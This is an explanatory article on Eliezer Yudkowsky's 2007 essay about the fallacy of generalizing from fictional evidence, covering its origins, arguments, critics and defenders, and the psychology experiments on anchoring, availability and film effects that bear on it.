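# Yudkowsky's "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence"

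## What does the post say, and where did it come from?

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, who posted it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 16 October 2007. He wrote it about a common response to his attempts to introduce the subject of advanced AI. More than half the time, he reports, people first brought up science fiction. They mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots; *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules and feed them a simulated world; or Isaac Asimov's stories about robots whose built-in laws forbid them to harm humans. Yudkowsky thinks such works are a bad place to start, even for someone who knows they are fiction.

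The wiki of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's old blog posts, has an entry titled *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*. It defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". Fictional events never happened, and writers select them for their effect on an audience, so even a whole library of novels is not a fair sample of what does happen. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* (MinibearRex, 2011) quotes an older wiki summary, according to which the data set does not represent the world and anyone who reasons from it ends up with an inadequate model. "Logical fallacy" is a loose label, because the mistake lies in what a person accepts as evidence, and the reasoning that follows may be valid.

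### From a conference talk to a book

In 2007 Yudkowsky was 28 and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had co-founded, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a contributor's biography from his blogging years on the *Global Catastrophic Risks* website, his main work was decision theory for agents that can rewrite their own source code, followed by human rationality. He was also blogging at "the econblog Overcoming Bias" and aimed to turn the material into a book, according to the same page.

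Overcoming Bias was a group blog about systematic errors in human judgment and what to do about them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started it in late 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it often, and LessWrong's archive has 31 of his posts for October 2007 alone. The essay was part of this running series and relies on the posts around it. "Priming and Contamination" and "Cached Thoughts" had appeared the week before. "Hold Off On Proposing Solutions" appeared the next day and discusses the psychologist Norman Maier's rule that a group should talk a problem through before anyone suggests an answer. Opening a discussion of AI with *The Matrix* breaks a very similar rule.

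The phrase is older than the post, but it is unclear by how much. LessWrong's wiki now traces it to a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2003, without giving a title or venue. An older LessWrong page, *Generalization from fictional evidence*, has the same definition but doesn't mention the talk. The one candidate is "Posthumanity: A Nice Place To Live?", a talk by Yudkowsky listed in *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale* (Hughes, 2003). James Hughes, the secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, sent this programme to a mailing list in April 2003. The conference was for people interested in using technology to go beyond the limits of the human body. In the abstract, Yudkowsky invites the audience to step outside "the human space" and look around. This resembles one of his complaints in 2007, that films hide how many kinds of mind there could be, but the abstract doesn't mention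 films or novels. The wiki is therefore the only source for the 2003 date.

The record is clear from 2006 onward. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) uses the full phrase and defines it as a "mix of anchoring and availability". In anchoring, a first number or idea influences a later estimate, even when people know that number or idea is irrelevant. Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The text is a draft, dated 31 August 2006, of a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. In the draft, Yudkowsky discusses the fallacy at the end of a review of laboratory experiments and presents it as an application of them.

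A year to the day after the date on that draft, he returned to the idea in a blog post, *Making History Available*, which opens with a short version of the fallacy and then turns to the opposite mistake. The October essay followed about six weeks later. In it he leaves out almost all of the experiments and never uses the word "anchoring". He writes in ordinary language about thoughts that become available, priming and skewed frames. Most of the examples that people now remember first appeared there. A reader needs the chapter as well as the essay to get Yudkowsky's full argument, since the essay gives the cases but little of the psychology behind them.

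The planned book appeared in 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, with the essay in a part called "Seeing with Fresh Eyes", between "Stranger than History" and "The Virtue of Narrowness". The wording varies a little between edited versions (a film is "available" in one and "cognitively available" in another), but the argument is the same. People still study the essay, and reading groups that met in June and July 2026 linked to it on LessWrong.

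### A film remembered as a precedent

Yudkowsky starts from the obvious defence of mentioning *The Terminator*, which is that nobody claims the film is true, so mentioning it does no harm. He grants the premise that audiences do not take films for prophecies. In the second film, nuclear war breaks out on 29 August 1997, but people who had seen it did not spend that day in fallout shelters.

Yudkowsky thinks people instead behave as if they had watched the film's events happen on another planet much like Earth. Somebody says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", and someone else asks, but didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*? To Yudkowsky, the reply has exactly the logic, and even the tone, of "But didn't that lead to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri?" The speaker treats the film as something that happened once and might happen again. They don't have to believe the film is true to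 do this. They only have to think of it when looking for a precedent, without registering at that moment that someone made it up.

Yudkowsky's evidence is what he had heard people say and how they had said it. He hedges ("as far as I can tell") and gives no count of conversations or news stories in either the essay or the 2006 chapter. Someone who brings up killer robots may also be joking, or may want a quick name for a worry they hold on other grounds, and tone of voice is weak evidence for telling these apart. His diagnosis is best read as a hypothesis about how people think, and the experimental case for it is in the chapter.

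Yudkowsky's most convincing example is a mistake of his own. During a discussion of whether machines wired to the brain would make people much more intelligent, someone remarked that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, did not seem to think so. The evidence was Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, a murder mystery among a few hundred people who have skipped forward in time and found the rest of humanity gone. One of them, Tunç Blumenthal, comes from the latest and most advanced era, but he does not seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly: "But Tunç lost most of his hardware! He was crippled!" He then realized that he was treating events in a novel as evidence.

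Yudkowsky had accepted the novel as a historical record and argued only over how to read it, objecting that Blumenthal had lost hardware. But Blumenthal never existed, so he had no hardware to lose. "There is no *was* of Tunç Blumenthal," Yudkowsky writes. He says one could legitimately say that Vinge chose to depict the character as crippled, for reasons that may or may not have had to do with his personal best forecast. That is a true statement about a real person. Novels therefore carry some information about their authors, and this statement deserves whatever weight Vinge's opinion deserves, less a good deal because he may only have needed the plot to work.

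Near the top of the essay, Yudkowsky writes that some people defend "their use of the example". He later admits that the word "example" was a mistake in his first draft, which he left in on purpose. An example is an instance of something, and *The Matrix* is not an instance of machines taking over. Once somebody calls it one, the film has been accepted as a case, and the argument moves on to whether it is typical. He also mentions a related error, which he calls arguing from imaginary evidence. For example, a speaker says that a trip to the rainbow's end would turn up a pot of gold, and takes this as proof of being right. The speaker is treating a prediction as though someone had already checked it.

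Availability explains why a film comes to mind, but not why people think they know what the things in it are like. Yudkowsky explains this with a second mechanism, categorization. Somebody who sees three zebras forms a category and expects the next striped, horse-shaped animal to be fast and good to eat, like the others. The Borg of *Star Trek* are half-machine beings who share one collective mind and forcibly absorb everyone they meet. A viewer who sees three of them on a screen forms a category in the same way, and its members are cold and pitiless, wear black and walk with a heavy mechanical tread. When a scientist later describes a device that links brains to computers, the viewer immediately puts the people who would use it in that category.

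Journalists who react this way do not expect the Borg to arrive, but here too they go wrong by starting with the question of whether the future will contain Borg. They do not ask how anyone could know that computer-assisted telepathy makes people less nice, or notice that no one has ever seen a Borg. Yudkowsky calls the result a racial stereotype based on "literally zero evidence". He gives an evolutionary explanation for the effect, which is that our ancestors had no moving pictures, and what they saw with their own eyes was true. He asks what a two-hour film will do if a glimpse of a single word can shift people's estimates. Experiments would have to settle whether film has that power.

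### History remembered as a story

*Making History Available* describes what Yudkowsky calls the inverse error, "failing to be sufficiently moved by historical evidence". People treat some fiction as history, but they also treat a great deal of history as fiction. If asked, they would say that the fall of Rome really happened, but they take it in as they would a novel, and it moves them far less than it should.

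Yudkowsky again uses himself as the example. He had once given what he calls a mysterious answer to a mysterious question, an explanation that only renamed the puzzle. He later saw that he had repeated the mistake of the vitalists, who explained life by a special force, the *élan vital*. He had read about vitalism, but he thinks he would probably not have repeated the mistake if he had lived through its rise and collapse. In the 2006 chapter he cites a more ordinary case of the same problem, a study of people on flood plains who could not imagine a flood larger than the ones they had experienced.

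As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposes imagining the past as something that happened to oneself. One would remember being sure that slavery was right and then changing one's mind, or living under an empire that had always been there until it fell. To correct for the bias of history books, one should remember being a thousand peasants for every ruler. This remedy deliberately uses the vividness that makes films dangerous, but a remark about causes reconciles the two posts. Light reaching the eye is one causal chain leading back to an event, and a history book is another. A film about a robot war has no such chain, because a screenwriter invented the war. How strongly something moves us should therefore depend on its connection to a real event, but Yudkowsky thinks our feelings depend on how lifelike it looked instead.

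### Who chose the question?

The October essay also argues that a question's framing shapes its answer, a point that holds even if films don't change anyone's estimates. Journalists asked Yudkowsky, "Will the future be like *2001*, or will it be like *A.I.*?" In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. In *A.I.* (2001), a robot boy longs for the love of his human mother. Yudkowsky compares the journalists' question to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. The budget question sounds open but leaves out everything else a budget might contain. One commenter under the essay pointed out that the question about the films has a simple answer, "No". That is correct, but it gives the journalist nothing to write down and keeps the conversation on the films' scenarios.

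Yudkowsky argues that opening a discussion of AI by refuting a film skews it, just as endorsing the film would. He writes that someone who wanted to corrupt the debate could do it very effectively by making everybody begin by refuting *Terminator*. In an argument about gun control, neither side would let the host introduce them by their opponents' nickname for them, and he sees no reason to give Hollywood that privilege by accident. Starting from *The Matrix* makes people picture marching robot armies and a long struggle that humans lose, while he wants them to consider a superintelligence that wins at once by means nobody foresaw. It also leads people to ask which side will win and which side should, and sets a mood of entertainment in which the expert's job is to supply an amazing vision.

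He then lists what is missing. The first item is the range of possible minds, since "artificial intelligence" covers many different designs and a film shows only one. The second is how much the future depends on initial conditions, which here would include what the first builders put into their machine. The third is the power of an intelligence greater than ours, along with the argument that we cannot predict what it would do (roughly, that anyone who could foresee a chess master's every move would be a master too). The fourth is people who take the matter seriously and try to do something about it beforehand. Behind the list is the claim that a storyteller has to commit to a single course of events, while a forecaster should spread probability over many. This claim needs separate examination.

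Yudkowsky thinks the worst harm of using other authors' imaginations is that people stop using their own. He quotes George Orwell on ready-made phrases, which come "rushing in" to do a writer's job and blur the meaning. He also quotes Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a partly fictionalised memoir, on a student who could not write a word about the town of Bozeman. She was trying to recall something she had heard about it that was worth repeating, and didn't realise she could go and look for herself. "Remembered fictions rush in and do your thinking for you," Yudkowsky concludes. It makes sense to rank this harm worst because a person who knows that a film has skewed an estimate can at least try to correct it, but nobody corrects for a possibility they never considered. One commenter laughed that Yudkowsky had ended a warning against relying on other people's imaginations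 with a long passage from somebody else's book.

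## Why can a story not stand in for a forecast, and what is fiction still good for?

Yudkowsky's case against using fiction as a forecast begins with how stories get chosen, an argument he took from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overrate scenarios that make good stories, because those scenarios feel familiar. He calls this the good-story bias. As an example, he notes that hardly anyone makes a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilization to replace it. He thinks this outcome may be much more probable than human heroes driving off monsters or robot warriors, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch".

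Bostrom advises raising one's credence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones. He expects this to shift probability towards disasters that are hard to sell as a story, and "possibly" to raise the total risk. He is right to say only "possibly", because a future in which nothing terrible happens is also boring, so anyone following his advice has just as much reason to raise its probability. He also leaves his premise as a supposition and calls the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

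Yudkowsky also cites a short post on the biases of science fiction that Robin Hanson wrote in 2006. Most of it is a 1990 quotation from John Cramer, a physicist who also wrote novels. Cramer thought good storytelling was incompatible with accurate prophecy. A technology that is too powerful ruins the suspense, so writers hold it back. They keep the future recognizably like the present to avoid losing the reader, and they follow a handful of people through changes that would really involve thousands. They also can't create characters much more intelligent than themselves.

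Most of these faults skew stories in a known direction, so a reader could try to correct for them by imagining a stranger future with stronger tools and far more people. The limit on characters' intelligence is harder to correct for, because knowing that a character is too stupid doesn't tell the reader what a smarter one would have done.

Cramer found science fiction writers' record as prophets unimpressive. The economist Simon Kuznets rated them above economists, according to his student Robert Fogel, quoted in Econlib (2006). Economists in 1850 wrote that recent progress had been too great to continue, and economists at the end of the century wrote the same, so Kuznets said that science fiction came closest to an accurate forecast. A commenter under *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* offers a reason for doubt, which is that people remember hits such as Arthur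 C. Clarke's geostationary satellites and forget misses such as space pirates who navigated by slide rule while robots served them rum. The novelists were right that technical progress would go on, but that prediction is very coarse and doesn't support any particular plot.

### One line through the future

Even if a reader could correct for all of this, Yudkowsky thinks a story's form would still keep it from standing in for a forecast. A forecaster who doesn't know what will happen can divide probability among the possibilities, producing a probability distribution. A novelist can't, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a parody. In it, Bob Merkelthud creeps into an alien spacecraft, glancing right and then left, or left and then right. He carries a titanium Space Sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%, with the remaining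 5% left for outcomes too minor to list. The parody also gives a significant chance that Susan Wifflefoofer went in his place, and says that scholars disagree about whether the monsters eat him.

Yudkowsky says the author of a story can't say "I don't know", even though the characters can be ignorant. The author has to decide every detail, down to the colour of a character's earrings.

Readers objected that a story might be one sample from a distribution. One had tried writing fiction by the rules of a role-playing game, with dice deciding what happened. Yudkowsky answered that he was objecting to what a story states, regardless of how the writer arrived at it. In his example, a rational analysis of the stock market might give a 60% chance of a rise and a 40% chance of a fall. Rolling a ten-sided die, getting a 7 and firmly announcing that the market will go down is no substitute for that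 analysis.

Another commenter had a better version of the objection. Programs that play the board game Go can judge a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins, so sampling futures does sometimes work. It works in Go because the program has the rules and can play as many games as necessary. A novel is a single sample, and it is shaped partly by the need to keep people reading. Adding more novels doesn't fix this, because the same need shapes them too. But Yudkowsky's die-roll answer only rules out relying on one story. If somebody could generate thousands of stories by a process that resembled the world, counting their endings would be a reasonable way to forecast, though finding such a process would remain a problem.

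### What each detail costs

A story also needs many specific details, and each one makes it less likely to come true. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, so it can never be higher than the probability of A alone. If a scenario has ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With twenty such details, it is about 1%. People often feel that a more detailed account is more likely, a tendency psychologists have studied in experiments.

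*Burdensome Details*, an Alignment Forum entry, explains that a person needs evidence for every detail they assert, while the details they make no claim about "can be summed over". The claim that machines might one day take power from people therefore has the combined probability of every way it could happen, while the claim that it will happen as in *The Matrix* has the probability of only one of those ways. The film's short title makes this hard to notice because it makes all the assumptions seem like a single package.

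People who mention the film seldom expect that exact plot and usually mean "something like this". That defence works, but it changes their claim to one about a range of outcomes. They then have to say what the range includes and why it is likely, and details from the film, such as the capsules, don't help them do that.

Yudkowsky then turns to how anybody comes to consider one outcome out of so many. A person who opens by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, he writes, has jumped to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence that would make it worth considering. A bit of evidence is evidence strong enough to double the odds of a hypothesis. A 100-bit proposition starts at odds of 1 to 2^100, or roughly one chance in 10^30, and each bit doubles them:

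| Bits of evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2^100 | practically zero |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 105 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

A debate over "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" is about the last seven bits, which take the idea from one chance in five to near-certainty. The other 98 went into finding the hypothesis. Finding it means weighing what one knows and doesn't know, widening one's margins of error and allowing for surprises nobody has thought of. It also means resisting absurdity bias, the habit of rejecting a possibility because it sounds strange. Someone who starts from the film, even to refute it, skips this work.

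Yudkowsky doesn't derive the figure of 100 bits, and it is best read as an illustration. A detail with an 80% chance adds only about a third of a bit, so the ten details above add up to a little over three bits. Reaching 100 bits would take something like ten details with a one-in-a-thousand chance each. The general point holds at lower figures, but it weakens as the claim gets vaguer, and at three bits it is very weak.

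### How much an author's opinion is worth

Yudkowsky allows that a novelist's choices deserve some weight, as with Vernor Vinge's unimpressive traveller from the future, Tunç Blumenthal. He doesn't say how much, but the ordinary rule for evidence supplies an answer that isn't in his text. A scene is evidence of its author's opinion only to the extent that the author would have been less likely to write it if they held the opposite opinion.

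Suppose Vinge had a 90% chance of making Blumenthal unimpressive if he thought brain implants would do little for intelligence, and an 80% chance if he thought they would do a great deal. The second number is high because of Cramer's limit: Vinge could hardly write a character far cleverer than himself. The ratio is 9 to 8, which is about a sixth of a bit of evidence about Vinge's opinion, and even less about implants themselves. A reader learns almost nothing from a scene that the author would write whether or not it was likely. An essay in which Vinge gave his forecast and his reasons would be much stronger evidence.

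### Labels, hypotheticals and new ideas

Many of Yudkowsky's readers accepted that fiction is poor evidence but defended it on other grounds. One described a film title as lossy compression, which shortens a message by discarding detail. Explaining life in a simulated world takes a long time, while asking "you saw *Matrix*?" takes a second. That reader conceded that the compression is very noisy. He also said he had underestimated contamination, the effect in which almost any information present can influence a judgment, and would be more careful.

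Another reader asked whether he could cite *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel in which an AI's moral programming fails in conditions its designer never considered. He wanted to use it as an example of what could happen, without suggesting that it had. Such a hypothetical is fine in principle, but someone replied that a vivid case makes a problem clearer and also makes it seem more likely than others. That person had given talks on self-replicating killing machines in space, and had also noticed that some listeners stopped taking the subject seriously because it sounded like science fiction. Citing a novel can therefore raise or lower people's estimate of how likely a problem is, depending on the audience.

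A detailed story is not a reliable test of whether an idea is coherent. *Truth from fiction* (2010), a post on the blog Rationally Speaking, argues that feeling realistic is a poor guide to being realistic. A novelist can also avoid the hard parts, so writing the idea out may not expose its contradictions.

A story is more useful when it gives readers a rule they can reason from themselves. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. One commenter worked out, before she knew of any research on the subject, that robots obeying this law would have to lock everyone in padded cells, away from ice cream and rock-climbing. Her conclusion follows from the wording of the law, so the events in Asimov's plots have no bearing on whether it is sound.

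The best-known defence of fiction on LessWrong, Wei Dai's *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), argues that fiction can provide insight even if it can't provide much evidence. By insight he mainly means a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should have given a probability well above zero. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would already have considered every hypothesis, so it would have no use for insight. For people, an insight is like a mathematical proof that they could in theory have found alone, but reading it saves a great deal of work. Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, for example, gave him the idea that intelligence may be the ultimate power in the universe.

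If most of the work lies in finding the right hypothesis, as in the argument about bits, a source of new hypotheses might be very useful. But reading an idea in a novel supplies hardly any of the 98 bits. One of Wei Dai's commenters thinks it supplies a few, because someone probably thought about the idea before writing it down, and even a silly suggestion is better than a random one. That seems right, so an idea from a novel should go on the list of possibilities with a low probability, which only evidence from outside the novel should raise.

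Another commenter on the same post argued that in a sane world, people would get such ideas from serious analysis of what could happen, not from novelists looking for an entertaining setting. He contrasted *The Terminator* with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The person he was answering agreed, but pointed out that most people would never have come across these ideas if they had waited for serious studies.

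In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson writes that academics almost never discuss the more distant future, because it is so hard to say anything rigorous about it and they don't want to look like the wishful thinkers who dominate the subject. Most of the discussion takes place in science fiction, where a minority of authors try hard to be realistic.

Somebody also asked Yudkowsky whether he still thought science fiction was good training for thinking about the future. The answer in the thread was that people who read none of it tend to picture the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, because they haven't encountered a hundred different scenarios. Someone who has read a hundred incompatible futures is less likely to treat any one of them as a precedent than someone who has seen a single film.

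*Learning from counterfactuals* (Gyrodiot, 2020) adds a use for fiction that involves no hypotheses about the world. Invented events can teach people about themselves. Gyrodiot rehearsed reactions in fiction before needing them in life, and still draws on how imagined catastrophes felt.

### Orwell's boot and the futurists' scenarios

Stuart Armstrong's *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* (2013) gives the clearest case of a novel supplying a hidden premise. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the future is a boot stamping on a human face forever. Armstrong had heard people argue, and had argued himself, that dictatorship is an "absorbing state", one that a country can enter but can leave only through revolution. If surveillance made revolution impossible, the dictatorship would be permanent. He checked this against history and found little support. Robespierre's own government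 removed him, and the Terror didn't last a year. The worst of Stalinism ended with Stalin, and Gorbachev loosened his own regime. Orwell had also expected British democracy not to survive the Second World War.

Commenters found weak points in Yudkowsky's argument. One said that anyone who picks out the worst tyrants will find that their successors look mild, just as the children of very tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents. Another said that specialists in international relations take the instability of dictatorships for granted, so Orwell's novel can't have misled everyone. This reader also argued that Orwell had explained how his particular regime would keep itself in power, and that examples of other regimes don't refute that explanation. Someone replied that Orwell had only imagined how the regime might do so.

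Armstrong's evidence that the belief came from fiction is weak. It consists of conversations and the fame of one book, and people can arrive at the same worry by thinking about cameras. He grants that advanced surveillance might make such a regime possible. His method is still sounder than his account of the belief's origin. He took an assumption that felt like common knowledge, asked where it came from, and looked for real cases.

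In *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), Dale Carrico, a persistent critic of futurists, responded to a reader's remark that hard-core futurists had begun to dismiss science fiction as irrational. He suspected they were jealous, since they compete with novelists for the same readers and, he wrote, write worse. He argued that futurists' scenarios are themselves science fiction, without the characters, suspense or plot, and that futurists deny writing fiction and "pretend to be social scientists of some kind". When a commenter pointed him to Yudkowsky's argument, Carrico replied with a one-line joke about Yudkowsky's self-regard.

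The jealousy doesn't matter here, because a person with bad motives can still be right about stories. The rest of the charge is harder to dismiss. A story with its characters removed still has no probabilities attached, so a scenario that gives dates but no odds has the same defect as a novel. Carrico makes an exception for the futurist Jamais Cascio, who insists on presenting several scenarios at once and offers none of them as a prediction. This is close to what Yudkowsky asks for.

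A late commenter on the essay objected that Yudkowsky's own posts rarely use probability distributions either, and that the only ones in this post are fictional. This doesn't refute the essay, because an argument about method isn't a forecast. The commenter also complained, more fairly, that Yudkowsky never estimates how common the mistake is or how much harm it does.

### A fallacy or a bias?

The fallacy Yudkowsky describes closely resembles hasty generalization, which the textbook chapter *Fallacies of Presumption* defines as treating evidence as sufficient when it is "unrepresentative or insufficient". The old wiki summary that MinibearRex quoted fits this definition well. Fiction is the extreme case because it provides no real instances. Someone who seriously cites *The Terminator* as a precedent is making an argument, so it is fair to call the error a fallacy.

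Much of what worries Yudkowsky is a bias rather than a fallacy, because it involves no argument. A viewer who never mentions the film may still find robot armies easier to imagine than anything else and shift their estimates accordingly. Bostrom's name for his version is therefore more accurate, and Yudkowsky's own 2006 definition, a mix of anchoring and availability, also describes a bias. The two need different treatment because a person can withdraw a bad argument once somebody points it out, but a skewed estimate may stay skewed. Yudkowsky himself wrote in February 2009 that telling people about the fallacy "doesn't make it go away", and that they may go on generalizing from a story as if they had seen it happen.

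### When a story is a valid argument

He wrote this in a defence of fiction, *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (Yudkowsky, 2009). He had just published a long story about humans meeting two alien species with incompatible moralities. One reader found himself agreeing with it more and more, and took that as a sign of manipulation. Hanson had similar doubts. He argued that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a good writer can sway them by choosing which dilemmas they see and in what order. He preferred to read philosophers, whose explicit style leaves less room for "sneaky persuasion".

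Yudkowsky replied that fiction communicates experience, which can be a legitimate part of a moral argument. He called *Uncle Tom's Cabin* a valid argument against slavery as well as a powerful one. In his view, human morality rests partly on the capacity to feel another person's suffering, and a novel that makes readers feel what it is like to have a husband or child sold engages the capacity that should decide the question. He also thought abstract argument was easier to abuse, because anyone can write "Slavery is good for the slave", but a believable story in which that is true would be much harder to write.

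Yudkowsky still held, as in 2007, that a story can't be a rational projection. But a story can show the reader what one case is like, and a moral argument of this kind needs that rather than a forecast. As he acknowledges, the argument also depends on a fact that the story can't establish. If the slaves had felt nothing, the book would have been "a lie in a deeper sense than being fictional". One commenter added that conveying an experience may require narrative but not invention, so a true account could serve the same purpose.

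Stories also convey quantity poorly, even in ethics. In a debate over whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a dust speck in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people, Armstrong posted a short story about the torture victim. Yudkowsky thought the proper reply was an equally large number of stories about dust specks. He tried to send the mailing list a message repeating "DUST SPECK" for about a thousand lines, but the software blocked it.

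## Does psychology show that films and novels distort people's estimates?

If generalizing from fiction is partly a bias, experiments can test for it. In his 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky thought existing experiments were already strong evidence of the bias. They came from heuristics and biases, a research programme started by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to study mental shortcuts and the systematic errors they cause. Its findings include anchoring and availability, the two parts of Yudkowsky's "mix".

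### The experiments in the chapter

In the standard demonstration of availability, from 1973, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether a word picked at random from an English text is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people chose the first letter. R is more common as the third letter, but words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park".

Research on causes of death is closer to the case of films, because it concerns events that people mostly hear about from others. In a 1978 study, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people greatly overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease kills about 16 times as many, and they thought homicide was more common than diabetes or stomach cancer. Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers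 and compared the coverage with people's errors. The correlations were very strong (.85 and .89, where 1 would be a perfect match), but they don't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since dramatic deaths may interest editors and readers alike.

To demonstrate anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. People who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and people who saw 65 gave a median estimate of 45. Yudkowsky gives the lower wheel number as 15, but it is 10 in the original article. Paying people for accuracy didn't shrink the effect.

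Later experimenters found that anchors didn't have to be plausible. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) had people consider the year 1215 or 1992, then asked them when Einstein first visited the United States. These dates affected answers as much as the more plausible 1905 and 1939. In a supermarket study, a sign saying "Limit 12 per customer" led shoppers to buy more cans of soup. Psychologists came to call such effects contamination.

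The chapter also says that added detail often makes a scenario more convincing, though it can only lower the scenario's probability. At a congress of professional forecasters, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was in 1983. They asked another group about a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

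People make the same mistake with money at stake. In one experiment, 125 students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of coloured die rolls, and 65% chose a sequence that contained a shorter option in full, so it could only come up if the shorter one did too. In another study, business students about to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, which included that flight.

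Yudkowsky doesn't list added detail as part of his mix, but the forecasting study is the closest of these experiments to his worry about stories. Experts who were given a very short plot about the future estimated a higher probability because of it. Yudkowsky also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism and neglecting emergency services that would help in any disaster.

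### From a wheel of fortune to a film

None of these experiments used a film or a novel. Yudkowsky extends their results to fiction by asking rhetorically how much greater an effect we should expect from a whole book or a television show if a brief look at an anchor has a substantial effect. He asks a similar question in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, but starts from a glimpsed word instead of an anchor.

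The question is based on the assumption that the effect grows with exposure. It might, but the Einstein study gives some reason for caution, because making the stimulus more extreme didn't strengthen its effect. A date seven centuries too early shifted estimates no more than a plausible one did. A long film also gives viewers more time to notice that it is implausible.

A film is also hard to treat as an anchor because the number on the wheel is in the same units as the answer, whereas *The Terminator* doesn't give a probability that AI will start a nuclear war. A viewer might raise their estimate because they treat the film as a case in which the war happened, or lower it because they class robot wars as something that happens in films. The anchoring experiments don't show which is more likely.

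Yudkowsky phrased the step from anchoring experiments to films as a question, but by 2011 Intelligence Explosion's *Not Built to Think About AI*, an essay for general readers, was asserting it outright. The essay warns that "your brain will be tempted to anchor on The Terminator" and then adjust too little. Its evidence is the wheel-of-fortune experiment, and it misstates the question put to subjects as how many countries there are in Africa.

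### Anchoring held up better than priming

Yudkowsky assured readers in 2006 that researchers had already tried the obvious ways to eliminate these effects. Since then, psychologists have repeated many famous experiments and often failed to get the original results.

Anchoring has replicated well. In the Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 effects with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. All four of their anchoring questions produced a larger effect than the original research had. The two effects they could not reproduce at all were both examples of priming, in which a hint is supposed to change what people think or do without their noticing. Seeing an American flag didn't make people more conservative, and seeing a picture of money didn't make them more supportive of the existing social system.

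Research on priming with words has also had replication problems. In a well-known experiment from the 1990s, students who had worked with words about old age walked away more slowly. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) timed the walk with infrared sensors, they found no slowing unless the experimenters expected it.

This matters more for the essay than for the chapter. Glimpsing a word reliably helps people recognize related words, so Yudkowsky was right that it makes compatible thoughts more available. But he also wrote that such a glimpse has a "demonstrated strong influence on probability estimates", and that claim now deserves much less trust than the anchoring results.

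### Two disaster films

A direct test would ask people who have just watched a film how likely its events are and compare their answers with those of people who haven't seen it. The closest thing to this on a national scale came on 20 November 1983, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. More than half of American adults watched it. Its director said he wanted to "clobber" his audience. Both anti-nuclear groups, which organized viewing parties to attract recruits, and conservatives, who feared public hysteria, expected the film to have a large effect.

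*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports telephone surveys of random national samples, taken before and after the broadcast of *The Day After* on the same evening. The film did not transform people's views of armaments or nuclear war. The one surprise was that people rallied round President Reagan, even though the film had seemed to attack his nuclear policy. *Time* magazine reported a poll in which more people thought nuclear war was *less* likely after watching. This is only one poll, but its result is the opposite of what we would expect if viewers treated the film as a precedent.

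Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much more change. They surveyed households two weeks before *The Day After* aired and again afterwards. People's estimates of the probability of nuclear war had changed, and they had become more pessimistic about surviving one and about their own power to prevent it. But many of the changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film, and Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity around it had contributed.

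It is unclear whether this result supports Yudkowsky. A topic that fills the news comes to mind easily, as availability predicts, and here a film had put the topic in the news. But the publicity also included a lot of nonfiction. Right after the film, ABC showed a discussion with Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, Carl Sagan and others. Someone who changed their estimate after hearing them argue about deterrence was not necessarily generalizing from fiction.

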